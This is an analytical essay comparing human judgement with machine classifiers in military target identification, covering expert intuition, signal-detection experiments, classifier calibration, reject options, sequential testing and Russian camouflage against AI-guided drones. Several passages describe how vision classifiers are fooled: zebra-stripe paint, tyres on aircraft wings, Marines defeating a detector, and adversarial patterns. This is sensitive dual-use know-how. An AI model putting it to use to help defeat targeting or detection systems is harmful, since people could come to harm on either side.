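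A radar operator working in this way might recognise a contact as a patrol coming home, imagine what would follow if he left it alone, and expect it to turn towards its carrier. If it did not turn, he would have a reason to look again. Klein found that experts, unlike novices, are surprised when an expected event fails to happen. This is an advantage when cues are few, because a program can take account of a missing event only if it was designed or trained to predict that event.

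Nurses in intensive care for newborns are better evidence than any military example that experts use cues nobody has written down. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Kahneman and Klein report that interviewers identified a set of cues by asking the nurses about particular cases. Some of these cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which then went into a training programme.

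Recognition can also mislead people. Klein writes that someone who has formed an account of what is happening tends to explain away each fact that doesn't fit, and loses track of how much they have explained away. He reviewed 25 decisions that turned out badly and attributed 16 to lack of experience. Missing information was the next most common cause, followed by explaining away signs of trouble. He concluded that people mainly need more experience, and more accurate feedback on it.

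Collins is not convinced that experience reliably produces expertise. Klein's evidence came from interviews and observation rather than experiments, and often shows only that veterans know what to do in situations where novices don't. Collins would rather compare veterans with a simple statistical rule or with someone who has had basic training, which is the comparison that matters when choosing between people and machines.

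### HMS Gloucester

Early on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the British destroyer HMS Gloucester was off Kuwait near the American battleship USS Missouri. The official British despatch, printed in The Gazette, describes a fast-moving radar contact that left the coast 21 miles to the west. In less than a minute, the operations room team judged it to be a Silkworm anti-ship missile and fired two Sea Dart missiles, which destroyed it. According to an Associated Press report quoted by the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, the ship fired less than 50 seconds after detection. At about 600 miles an hour, a Silkworm would cover 21 miles in roughly two minutes.

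Klein tells the story of Michael Riley, an officer who was watching the radar. Connors, in *Psychologist Gary Klein has helped the US President make critical decisions*, a newspaper interview with Klein, explains that American warplanes returning to their carrier produced blips that looked identical to the missile's. Riley said afterwards that he knew it was a missile because it moved faster than the aircraft. Experts who replayed the radar tapes concluded that he could not have worked out its speed in the time he had.

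Further analysis suggested a different cue. Echoes from the land, known as clutter, hide a contact until it is some way out to sea. The missile flew lower than the aircraft and so took longer to emerge. Suppose the jets normally appeared one mile from the coast and the missile appeared three miles out. To someone used to the jets, the missile would seem to have crossed the extra two miles instantly. On this account, Riley noticed a real difference between the missile and the jets but mistook it for speed.

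The explanation fits the facts, but it is hard to test. The experts already knew that the contact was a missile when they looked for a cue that set it apart. They could show that the cue was on the tape, but not that Riley had used it. The despatch credits the whole operations room team and does not mention him, so other people's judgements may have contributed too.

A single success is also weak evidence of skill. An officer who is right 90% of the time is only 1.8 times as likely to get one case right as an officer who tosses a coin. An officer who called every fast contact a missile would certainly have got this one right, but would also have shot down the returning jets. Riley had watched many of those jets come back, and Connors mentions no occasion when the ship fired at one. That is some evidence of a low false-alarm rate, although it is easy to leave a jet alone when nothing about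 it looks odd.

The choice of cases matters as well. Klein told Connors's newspaper that he had found three routes to insight in more than 120 cases where insight played a crucial part. A collection chosen that way will contain few officers who had the same strong feeling about a friendly aircraft and fired. Those cases end up in accident inquiries, as the Vincennes shootdown did.

If the clutter explanation is right, a program could have used the cue too, by measuring how far from the coast each contact first appeared. But someone would first have had to discover that this distance mattered. Like the nurses, Riley may have picked up a useful cue before anyone had listed it.

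### When intuition deserves trust

Riley was sure of his judgement, but so was the crew of the Vincennes. Kahneman and Klein agree that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could foresee how each would perform. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt confident in making them.

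Kahneman and Klein propose judging an intuition by the conditions in which the person learned it. For the intuition to deserve trust, the setting must contain valid cues, which are stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also have had long practice in that setting, with quick, unambiguous feedback. An experienced fire commander's unease about a building deserves attention because buildings usually give some sign before they collapse in a fire, and commanders see many fires. A trader's feeling about a share price does not, because the price already reflects any useful public information.

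They think warfare has valid cues, and compare it to poker, where nobody can be certain of winning a hand but good play reliably improves the odds. Skill is therefore possible even against an opponent who bluffs. But a poker player can play thousands of hands, and often sees the other player's cards at the end.

Soldiers get far less practice with real attacks. In the Afghan incident reports that Keller and Katsikopoulos analysed, 7 of 1,060 incidents were suicide attacks. At that rate, a soldier who had been through 100 such incidents would have about an even chance of never having met a suicide bomber, and a soldier who had met one might not have survived to learn from it.

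Feedback is even worse, because a soldier who waves through a car carrying weapons may never find out. Some feedback is misleading, and settings where that happens are sometimes called "wicked". Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early 20th-century doctor who intuitively predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions came true because he was infecting them. Similarly, if a soldier at a checkpoint fires a warning shot at a harmless driver, who panics and accelerates, the soldier may take this as proof that his suspicion was right.

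But operators see friendly and civilian traffic every day and usually learn what it was, so they have a better chance of learning what normal traffic looks like than what an attack looks like. Kahneman and Klein note that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, and that they have trouble telling where their skill ends. Riley's experience was mainly of returning jets, which qualified him to say that this contact was not behaving like one. However, an unusual contact, such as an airliner that takes off 27 minutes late, need not be hostile.

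Research on other professions supports a similar division. The psychologist James Shanteau found that photo interpreters and test pilots showed expertise but intelligence analysts performed poorly, and he suggested that people judge static things better. Identifying a parked vehicle's type resembles photo interpretation, while inferring its crew's intentions is closer to intelligence analysis.

Training can make up for some of the missing practice. Klein recommends showing trainees many common cases along with different kinds of rare ones, and thinks a good simulation can sometimes teach more than direct experience. A simulator can also reveal the right answer immediately. But instructors can only include deceptions they have thought of, which is the same limit a program's designer faces. And when a real opponent changes methods, a veteran's experience of the old ones may mislead him without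 making him less confident.

Formulas have trouble in these conditions too. Kahneman and Klein agree that someone designing a formula needs a body of similar cases, a reliable measure of the outcome, and conditions that are unlikely to change enough to make the formula obsolete. Real attacks seldom meet any of these requirements. Kahneman and Klein think formulas clearly do better than people when cues are weak, because people miss weak patterns or apply them inconsistently, and when the setting is so predictable that most errors come from human lapses of attention. Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons of formulas with clinicians, of which 63 favoured the formula, 65 showed no difference and 8 favoured the clinician.

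In combat identification, the conditions for expert intuition favour experienced people at spotting departures from familiar traffic, but they give little reason to trust anyone's intuition about a kind of attack they have never seen. A person may still do better than a program against such an attack by reasoning about what the opponent wants, but that takes longer than recognition.

### Reliability and responsibility

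In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, an article for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Marijan argues that human judgement in war depends on having time to reason. She describes this judgement as weighing uncertainty, interpreting context and questioning assumptions, and thinks people lose the chance to do this when machines recommend targets faster than anyone can examine them. One of her examples also shows a limit of human judgement. After an American strike on a girls' school in southern Iran killed at least 157 people, many suspected that an AI system had chosen the target, but later reporting suggested that outdated intelligence was probably to blame. A person using the same intelligence could have made the same mistake unless they had thought to check how old it was.

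The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, also stresses context. A soldier who surrenders or falls wounded gains legal protection, though he still wears the same uniform and his rifle may be beside him. The ICRC argues that the law requires people to make such judgements and that they cannot hand this duty to a machine. In 2021 it called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are designed or used to attack people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and to restrict all others.

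Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made a narrower argument in 2026. The US Department of War had threatened to label it a supply chain risk unless it allowed "any lawful use" of the models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no person involved (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, and that without proper oversight the weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgement of trained troops. In a later statement quoted by TechCentral.ie, he said that using current models in this way would endanger both American troops and civilians.

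Amodei objects to frontier models as they were in early 2026, not to autonomous weapons in principle. He calls partly autonomous weapons vital, says fully autonomous ones may prove critical for national defence, and offered to work with the department on making them more reliable. His objection has little bearing on narrower systems such as Patriot and Aegis. His warning deserves weight because developers know their own models well, but his statement includes no error rates for the models or for the troops he compares them with.

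The reliability argument is that people will make fewer or less serious errors than machines, which a fair trial could disprove. The responsibility argument is that a person must decide to kill and answer for the decision. It could still hold if the machine made half as many mistakes as the person, but it gives no reason to expect the person to identify the object correctly. The ICRC relies on both arguments, since it objects to weapons with unpredictable effects and also insists that legal duties belong to people. A trial showing that a machine could reliably recognise surrender would partly address the concern about unpredictable effects, but it would not settle who should answer for the machine's mistakes.

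## Judging with little information and little time

Supporters of machines and supporters of human judgement each expect their side to cope better when cues are scarce. Testing this requires measuring how far accuracy falls as cues disappear and whether confidence falls with it. Confidence matters because a judge who feels sure will act on poor evidence instead of waiting, looking again or asking for help. The evidence on people is much better for accuracy than for confidence.

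### Soldiers with one blurred cue

In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024) had 79 American soldiers distinguish friends from enemies by a single cue, their camouflage. Each soldier first learned one friendly pattern and one enemy pattern. He then stood with a rifle controller among five large screens while a computer-generated figure walked towards him, and had to shoot enemies and let friends pass. Every figure was either a friend or an enemy, but the researchers laid one pattern over the other, so a figure at 65% clarity wore 65% of its own side's pattern and 35% of the other side's.

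In one session, a belt around the soldier's torso gave him an electric shock after every mistake, while in the other it only vibrated. The last column below applies the soldiers' average rates to a setting where 5 in 100 figures are enemies.

| Session and clarity | Enemies shot | Friends shot | Share of shots aimed at enemies, if 5 in 100 are enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock, 100% | 82% | 12% | 26% |
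| Shock, 65% | 77% | 27% | 13% |
| Vibration, 100% | 64% | 11% | 23% |
| Vibration, 65% | 81% | 29% | 13% |

Blurring the pattern reduced the soldiers' sensitivity, but it had a larger effect on their criterion, making them more willing to shoot. They shot more than twice as many friends. In the vibration session they also shot more enemies, so anyone who looked only at the hit rate would conclude that blurring had helped them.

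The rule for setting the criterion does not explain this shift. If the consequences of errors and the share of enemies stay the same, so does the likelihood ratio needed to justify firing, however blurred the pattern is. Under the textbook model, the average rates in the vibration session imply that soldiers required a ratio of about 2 before firing at a clear figure but only 0.8 before firing at a blurred one, so they would fire at a blurred figure even when the evidence slightly favoured a friend. These ratios are rough because each soldier made only 15 shooting decisions per session, spread over several levels of clarity, but there was a shift in the same direction in the shock session.

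The explanation may be that soldiers bring a habit of shooting at every target from training into a task where it doesn't help. Cantelon and colleagues mention an earlier study in which many participants said they had shot at every target because they thought this made them less likely to be "shot" themselves.

The threat of shock had no reliable effect on sensitivity or criterion, although earlier experiments had found that it made people shoot more friendly targets. The stress was probably too mild for a proper test. During the shooting task, heart rates were higher in the shock session than in the vibration session, but the soldiers did not report more anxiety, and their levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, were no different. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that soldiers judge as well under fire as they do in safety.

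The shocks lowered the soldiers' average confidence from 3.8 to 3.3 on a five-point scale, without making them measurably less accurate. The researchers report confidence by session and not by clarity, so their results don't show whether the soldiers were less confident about the blurred patterns, which they judged less accurately.

### One doubtful cue among four

People cope better when other cues remain. Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, had 30 staff and students play a shooting game in which friends and enemies differed in four ways: uniform colour, rifle type, walking direction, and whether the figure paused. Each of the ten rounds had ten friends and ten enemies. All four cues were reliable in the first and last rounds. In every other round, two of the friends or two of the enemies had one feature from the other side, such as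 a friend in the enemy's olive uniform.

These changes had no measurable effect on sensitivity. Participants shot more than 80% of the enemies in every round, and between 15% and 25% of the friends. But the researchers had changed only one cue in four, on two figures in twenty, and the other three cues on those figures were still accurate. The soldiers judging the blurred camouflage had no other cue. Results from a trial with plenty of cues are therefore little help in predicting how the same people will do with only one.

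Participants shot many friends even in the rounds where every cue was reliable, so some of the errors that investigators blame on poor information would presumably happen anyway.

Bryant and Smith report that participants became slightly readier to shoot when some enemies had friendly features. However, their formula gives a positive number for reluctance to shoot, and they interpret a positive number as eagerness, so their result implies that participants became slightly more reluctant. The hit rates fit this reading, since participants shot fewer enemies in the round where two enemies wore the friendly uniform than in the closing round. But participants' criterion for shooting may not have changed at all, because someone who judged every figure in the usual way would still have let those two enemies pass some of the time.

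### Imagining an ambush

The case for machines assumes that fear and the desire for revenge make judgement worse, but *Signal Detection on the Battlefield* (Becker, Mortensen and colleagues, 2011) found a more complicated effect. The researchers asked 249 students to imagine being ambushed in a hostile city, having the chance to take revenge on a fighter who had ambushed a friend, or visiting a foreign market. Each student imagined one of these scenes and then saw photographs of faces, each with a letter, E for "enemy" or F for "friend", that appeared for 10 to 50 milliseconds. Only the letter showed who was an enemy, and the researchers explained that ethnicity, sex and facial expression did not.

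Students who had imagined being ambushed were better at telling enemies from friends than those who had imagined the market, but they were also more inclined to call Arab men enemies. Both can be true because a person can read the letter more accurately and still require less evidence before calling an Arab man hostile. Thoughts of revenge strengthened the same bias without improving accuracy. According to the paper's summary, revenge reduced accuracy, but the discussion describes only a trend in that direction.

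Students who had imagined the market tended to call angry Western faces enemies. Both kinds of threat removed this bias, so the threatened students missed more of the Western enemies. Students who imagine an ambush are a poor substitute for soldiers who have survived one, so these results are best read as a warning against treating all emotion as noise. Fear may sharpen people's attention to the real cue but also lead them to rely on an uninformative one.

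### When a false alarm is cheap

Readiness to shoot is sometimes reasonable. According to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency relaying a report by Business Insider, Ukrainian soldiers sometimes fire at any drone they see, jam every radio-controlled drone in the area, or cut the optical fibres that control some drones. One soldier said that everyone in his unit carried scissors to cut the fibres. An executive at Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian drone maker, thought it may be better to shoot down any drone-like object flying towards you from less than 100 metres away.

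Suppose a soldier thinks that only one approaching drone in ten is hostile, and that losing a friendly drone is a thousandth as bad as being hit by an enemy one. Under the rule for setting the criterion, he should fire if the likelihood ratio of hostile to friendly is above 9 × 1/1,000, or 0.009. He should therefore fire even if the cues favour a friendly drone by 100 to 1. Trying harder to identify the drone would take time and rarely change what he should do.

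A mistake that matters little to the soldier may still do the army serious harm. The same executive named friendly fire and friendly jamming among the main causes of equipment losses at the front, though nobody seems to know how many drones Ukraine loses this way. Some units now tell their neighbours when and where their drones will fly. On the Russian side, UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet citing The Moscow Times, describes fire groups that shoot at any aerial object because nobody has told them about friendly flights. It says some soldiers then present the wreckage as Ukrainian to claim a reward.

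The calculation changes when the friendly drone is valuable. Focus' *Пілоти збивають дипстрайки* (January 2026) cites Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, as saying that interceptor drone crews have very little time to identify a target and that their commanders often demand results. Some crews have shot down Ukrainian long-range attack drones worth $300,000 each. Others leave unfamiliar aircraft alone in case they belong to Ukraine's intelligence services. If losing the friendly drone is a tenth as bad as letting an enemy one through, the required ratio in the earlier example rises from 0.009 to 0.9, so identification matters again.

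### A program without its best source

In 2020 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which studies foreign armed forces for the Pentagon, compared human analysts with a machine-learning system. Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Human Analysts In This Key Area* gives an account by Terry Busch, one of the agency's technical directors. The task was to determine whether a particular ship was in American waters. Four analysts used four different methods, the machine used two, and all concluded that it was.

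The agency then removed the feed from the Automatic Identification System, through which ships report their positions. This left mostly social media posts and other public reports that mentioned the ship. The analysts and the machine had the same material, but the machine's stated confidence fell further. Busch added that the machine still rated itself as "pretty right".

A program could adjust for a missing source by leaving out its likelihood ratio. Suppose the program starts from even odds and combines three independent sources with likelihood ratios of 20, 3 and 2. These multiply to 120, which gives a probability of 99%. Without the best source, the remaining ratios multiply to 6, which gives 86%. An analyst who has already seen the ship's position, or who is proud of a method, may find it harder to disregard the best source.

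But the test doesn't show that the machine was better calibrated. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgements that prove correct. Measuring it takes many cases, and Busch described one ship. If the ship was in American waters and the analysts still thought so, their higher confidence was closer to the truth. Nextgov describes the results as preliminary and reports no figures. Busch also said the agency had seen a machine "retrain itself to error".

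A year later an American general, Daniel Simpson, described the opposite result. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports his account of an experimental program for recognising missiles. The Air Force first gave the program data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to Simpson, the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, while its stated confidence was 90%. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 in favour, and accuracy of 25% means odds of 3 to 1 against, so the program overstated its odds of being right by a factor of about 27.

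If a wrong strike and a missed target are equally harmful, an attack makes sense only when the chance of being right is above 50%. An operator who trusted the program's figure would attack, but would not if they knew the true figure. If a missed target is ten times as harmful as a wrong strike, the cut-off drops to 9% and the operator would attack in either case. So overconfidence does most harm when the two errors are about equally harmful.

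The two accounts differ because the programs faced different problems. The intelligence agency took away a source, which a program can easily detect. The Air Force supplied complete data, but of an unfamiliar kind. Many classifiers compute a score for each category they were trained on and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. They do the same calculation for an overhead view of missiles as for a side view, and no step lowers the probabilities to account for an unfamiliar view.

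Both tests are old, and neither gives an error rate for current systems. The problem is broader than one program, though. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google compared several methods for estimating a classifier's confidence. As they made the test data less like the training data, accuracy fell and the confidence figures became less reliable with every method, although averaging several separately trained networks held up relatively well. More varied training data would help, but Defense One notes that pictures of pedestrians from every angle are much easier to get than pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles. Developers therefore also train on artificial images made from real ones.

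A classifier's confidence can also be wrong when the pictures are familiar. If developers train one on equal numbers of hostile and harmless objects, it will give a 90% probability that an object is hostile when the cues have a likelihood ratio of 9. Where only 5 objects in 100 are hostile, the same cues justify a probability of 32%. If somebody knows the new base rate, the correction takes one line of arithmetic, which a program will apply to every track but people find hard to make.

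Good calibration is not enough either. If 5 in 100 tracks are hostile, a judge who rates every track "5% likely to be hostile" is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity.

### Allowing the answer "unknown"

Developers can also let a classifier answer "unknown", which changes the results considerably. Suppose the earlier judge, with 90% hits and 10% false alarms, again assesses 100 tracks, 5 of them hostile. The judge now says "hostile" when the likelihood ratio is above 19, "not hostile" when it is below 1, and "unknown" otherwise.

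| Answer | Tracks | Hostile tracks among them |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Unknown | 10.5 | 1.7 |
| Not hostile | 86.0 | 0.5 |

The ship can now turn its other sensors on ten or eleven tracks instead of a hundred, and these include an average of 1.7 hostile tracks that the strict criterion would have missed. The judge is still no better at telling the two groups apart than before.

How wide the "unknown" range should be depends on the cost of waiting. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, published the general rule in 1957. Let q be the probability that the object is hostile, F the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss and U the cost of leaving the question open. Calling the object hostile costs (1−q) × F on average, and calling it harmless costs q × M. "Unknown" is the cheapest answer when

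U/M < q < 1 − U/F.

With F = 10, M = 100 and U = 1, the judge should answer "unknown" for any probability between 1% and 90%. If a missile may be on its way and the penalty for waiting rises fivefold to U = 5, the range shrinks to between 5% and 50%. Once U reaches about 9.1, the range disappears and the judge must choose between the other two answers.

This rule works only if q is trustworthy. The Air Force's program gave about 90% for answers that were mostly wrong, so given those penalties for error, it would have been right at the threshold for saying "hostile". Its problem was an unfamiliar picture, whereas Chow's rule deals with familiar pictures that could belong to either group. A separate check can catch unfamiliar pictures by measuring how far each new object is from the training examples and withholding a label if the distance is too great. If this check lets through 95% of ordinary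 objects, it needlessly sends the other 5% to a person, who may not have time for them in a busy area. It will also let through an unfamiliar object that resembles the training examples in the features it measures.

Participants in the shooting experiments had to either fire or let the figure pass. They could not say that they didn't know, an option that people otherwise always have and on which human caution most depends. Cantelon and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions offer more choices, such as shouting a warning. Their results therefore show only how soldiers choose when forced to. It would be unfair to compare those error rates with the error rate of a classifier that could decline the hard cases.

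### How many looks before deciding

"Unknown" is a useful answer mainly because another look may settle the matter. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a sequential test for deciding when to stop looking. The test starts with a likelihood ratio of 1 and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each new look. The judge says "hostile" if the product reaches an upper limit, "not hostile" if it reaches a lower limit, and otherwise looks again.

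The limits follow from the errors that the judge will accept. Suppose these are 1% for false alarms and 5% for misses. Then

upper limit = (1 − 0.05)/0.01 = 95

lower limit = 0.05/(1 − 0.01) ≈ 1/20.

The upper limit restricts false "hostile" judgements because any series of looks that ends in "hostile" is at least 95 times as probable from a hostile object as from another kind. Even if every hostile object were judged hostile, no more than about 1 in 95 of the others would be.

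If every look multiplies the ratio by 3, the ratio is 81 after four looks, just short of the upper limit, and 243 after five, so the judge needs five looks to say "hostile". If every look divides the ratio by 3, the judge needs only three looks to say "not hostile", because 1/27 is below the lower limit. "Hostile" takes more looks because the limits allow fewer false alarms than misses.

In practice, looks at the same object often disagree. Suppose a hostile object appears hostile on three looks out of four, and any other object does so on one look out of four. Each hostile-looking result then triples the likelihood ratio, and each opposite result divides it by 3. The judge says "hostile" once hostile-looking results outnumber opposite ones by five. On average, the judge needs 9.4 looks to decide about a hostile object and 5.9 to decide about any other. Wald and his colleague Jacob Wolfowitz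 later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer looks on average, if the looks are independent.

Now suppose that the judge has to decide after three looks. No object can reach the upper limit by then, since the highest possible ratio is 27. Some harmless objects will have reached the lower limit, but the test leaves 98% of hostile objects and 58% of the others undecided. The judge has to replace the limits with some simpler rule. With 5 hostile objects in 100, the possible rules give these results:

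| Rule | Hostile objects called hostile (of 5) | Others called hostile (of 95) | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three looks are hostile | 2.1 | 1.5 | 59% |
| At least two are hostile | 4.2 | 14.8 | 22% |
| At least one is hostile | 4.9 | 54.9 | 8% |
| Full test, no deadline | 4.8 | 0.4 | 93% |

Even the strictest of the three rules breaks both of the original limits. It calls 1.6% of the other objects hostile and misses 58% of the hostile ones. Which rule is least bad depends on how harmful each error is. If the two errors are equally harmful, the judge needs a ratio of 19 to fire, and only three hostile looks out of three are enough. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, a ratio of 1.9 is enough, and two hostile looks out of three justify firing. Under this second rule, almost four in five alarms are false, even though the judge has reasoned correctly.

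The soldiers in the camouflage experiment could also take more time, because the figure kept walking towards them. When mistakes led only to a vibration, they let blurred figures come closer before firing, much as they would under Wald's test. When mistakes led to a shock, they fired sooner on average and no longer gave blurred figures extra time. This did not measurably reduce their accuracy, but in combat a soldier who stops looking early may miss information that would have changed his mind.

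Machines have an advantage here because they can decide faster once evidence arrives, though they can't make it arrive sooner. If each look takes ten seconds, five looks take 50 seconds whoever is judging them. With 50 seconds available, a program that decides almost instantly can wait for all five looks, while a crew that spends 20 seconds passing on reports and deciding can use only three.

That advantage depends on the program assigning the right likelihood ratio to each look. If an unfamiliar object looks hostile from every angle for reasons unrelated to its allegiance, the correct ratio for each look is 1, meaning the look provides no evidence either way. A program that assigns each look a ratio of 3 will reach a combined ratio of 243 after five looks and be nearly certain that the object is hostile.

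People make the same mistake when they treat connected cues as separate. In the incident that prompted Beskrestnov's remarks, a Ukrainian crew shot down an American-made Switchblade 600 attack drone that another Ukrainian unit had launched after giving proper notice. According to his reconstruction, reported by Focus, a widely used monitoring system had marked the drone as hostile, so Ukrainian forces jammed it. The drone lost its control link, flew back to a reserve contact point and circled there. The interceptor crew saw a drone that was marked as hostile, behaved like an enemy and closely resembled the Russian V2U. If each of those cues were worth a ratio of 3, they would seem to multiply to 27. But the drone was circling only because it had been marked as hostile, so its behaviour added no evidence beyond the label, and the true total would be at most 9.

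## Repainting, decoys and disguise

Photographs of striped Russian army trucks began to circulate online at the end of May 2026. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, describes two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks. One has broad, zebra-like bands and the other has swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both extend over the wheels and tyres. Soldiers seem to have painted white over the usual dark green, perhaps with some black. People can spot these trucks much more easily than plain green ones, so the paint makes sense mainly as a defence against software.

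The most likely target is the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine has used since the spring against supply traffic far behind the front. It reportedly costs $6,000, according to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the American government. According to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian report relaying The Telegraph, the Hornet's developers trained it on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. The software may flag a vehicle, an operator selects it, and the drone flies into it unaided. Some experts suspect that the Hornet could also select targets itself, but a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a person always authorises the strike.

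### What people say about the stripes

Two specialists who spoke to RFE/RL expect the paint to have some effect. Geert De Cubber, of Belgium's military academy, thinks patterns missing from a drone's database would certainly affect its detector. Todd Humphreys, of the University of Texas, says the stripes push the trucks out of distribution, much as an overhead view did to the missiles in the US Air Force's test.

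Others doubt that the stripes work. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026) quotes a Russian military channel that thought they were unlikely to affect current software, but said this could only be settled in practice. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who says his drone regiment will burn the trucks however the Russians paint them, though he has an interest in saying so. Ukrainian experts cited by UNIAN object that such patterns were invented to mislead people aiming at large, distant ships, and so make almost no sense against machine vision. This objection is weak, because a pattern can disrupt a classifier for reasons unrelated to its original purpose.

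All of this is opinion, and no public trial measures the effect. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, but a count of burnt striped trucks would mean little unless we also knew how many striped and plain trucks the drones had flown past. The effect may also differ between drones. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says it depends on the quality of the sensors and software, and on any thermal cameras used with them.

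Humphreys also says that a person can easily detect the disguise, but this too is expert opinion. The photographs make it plausible, but they show trucks in daylight at close range, while an operator may see a small moving shape in a poor video feed.

Even if Humphreys is right, the operator may never get to use this ability. Newdick suggests that the paint is meant to work while the software searches by itself, before anyone looks closely. Suppose the software flags 80% of plain trucks but only 40% of striped ones, and the operator approves 95% of those it flags, striped or plain. The drones would attack 76% of the plain trucks and 38% of the striped ones. The paint would halve the share of trucks attacked without fooling the operator, because the operator never sees the trucks the software misses.

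Newdick points out that the paint could also backfire, because developers could train a drone to look for the stripes, which resemble nothing else on the battlefield. These trucks share roads with civilian traffic, and the main difficulty is normally telling the two apart. Suppose one truck in 20 is military, one military truck in ten has stripes, and so does one civilian truck in 10,000. Stripes would then have a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and 98% of striped trucks would be military.

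### Retraining and repainting

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Ukrainian developers would need to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and the Russians could then change the pattern. If the developers take L days to get an updated classifier onto the drones and the Russians change the pattern every P days, a pattern works for L/P of the time. If an update took three weeks, repainting every six weeks would protect the trucks half the time, and repainting every three weeks would protect them continuously.

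But the developers may not need thousands of photographs. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on 360 pictures of 15 kinds of military vehicle without camouflage. It did much worse on real pictures of camouflaged vehicles. The researchers then used image-editing programs to add artificial foliage and netting to the training pictures, still without including any real pictures of camouflaged vehicles. The detector's score on real camouflaged vehicles rose by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting, on a 100-point measure that rewards finding the right vehicles and penalises false detections.

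The method worked less well for multi-spectral camouflage, a covering meant to hide a vehicle from other sensors as well as from the eye. The editing programs had been trained on few examples of it. Even after the researchers tuned one program on 14 pairs of pictures, the gain was only 4.4 points. Zebra stripes are much easier to describe to an editing program, so striped trucks would probably resemble the easier cases. However, the test pictures were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, and a truck on a road is much harder to recognise from a drone.

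The L/P calculation also assumes that each new pattern defeats a classifier trained on the last one. If developers varied the paint at random in training, the classifier might stop depending on paint at all, and the cycle would end. This may not work, because according to Jatho and Kroll, models trained on one kind of image distortion can match or beat people on it but get no better at other kinds. Making the classifier accept more varied vehicles as military would also likely make it accept more civilian ones. De Cubber says that a program trained on military buses must not generalise to school buses.

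### Texture, colour and shape

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each colour at each point. In a convolutional network, a common design, the first layer passes small filters over the grid, and each filter responds to something simple, such as an edge or a change from green to brown. Later layers combine these responses to detect textures and then parts such as wheels. The last layer computes a score for each category from a weighted sum of the responses. Training adjusts the weights until the network classifies most of the labelled examples correctly.

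This training procedure does not favour the outline of a truck over its colour. If nearly every Russian truck in the training pictures is dark green, or carries the "Z" that Russia paints on its vehicles, colour and lettering are useful evidence, so training gives them more weight. A person might use them too, but knows that removing the paint does not change what the vehicle is.

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested this difference with pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape 96% of the time. A standard network of the day did so 22% of the time. Training the same kind of network on pictures with scrambled textures raised its figure to 81%, and in 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported 87% for a model with 22 billion parameters.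 The gap has therefore narrowed a great deal, although a model of that size is far too large for the computer in a cheap drone. High-contrast stripes also put false edges inside the outline, so they may disturb a classifier that relies on shape.

Russian crews began using a similar trick on aircraft in about August 2023, when they laid old tyres on the wings of parked bombers, apparently to confuse missiles and drones that compare camera images with stored pictures. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Newdick treats this as confirmation of the tyres' purpose. Moore's statement is good evidence that the models have this weakness, but Moore did not say that the tyres had saved any aircraft.

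Unfamiliar movement can also defeat a detection system. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, recounts how engineers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent days training a system to detect people by having Marines walk around in front of it. The engineers then challenged eight Marines to reach the sensor undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept forward under a cardboard box and one walked behind the branches of a small fir tree. The system detected none of the eight.

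The story is second-hand, without published results, and the system is old. Still, it shows how little an opponent may need to know about a system to fool it. The Marines had no access to the program's weights, but they had supplied its training examples, so they knew it had been trained only on people walking. A human sentry would surely have noticed the box.

### Patterns calculated to defeat a model

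Whoever chose the zebra stripes apparently did not measure their effect on a Hornet first. The stripes differ from the training images, but that could lower the classifier's score a lot, a little or not at all. Researchers with a copy of the model can design a more effective pattern by calculating which changes would lower the score, making them, and repeating the process. The result is called an adversarial pattern.

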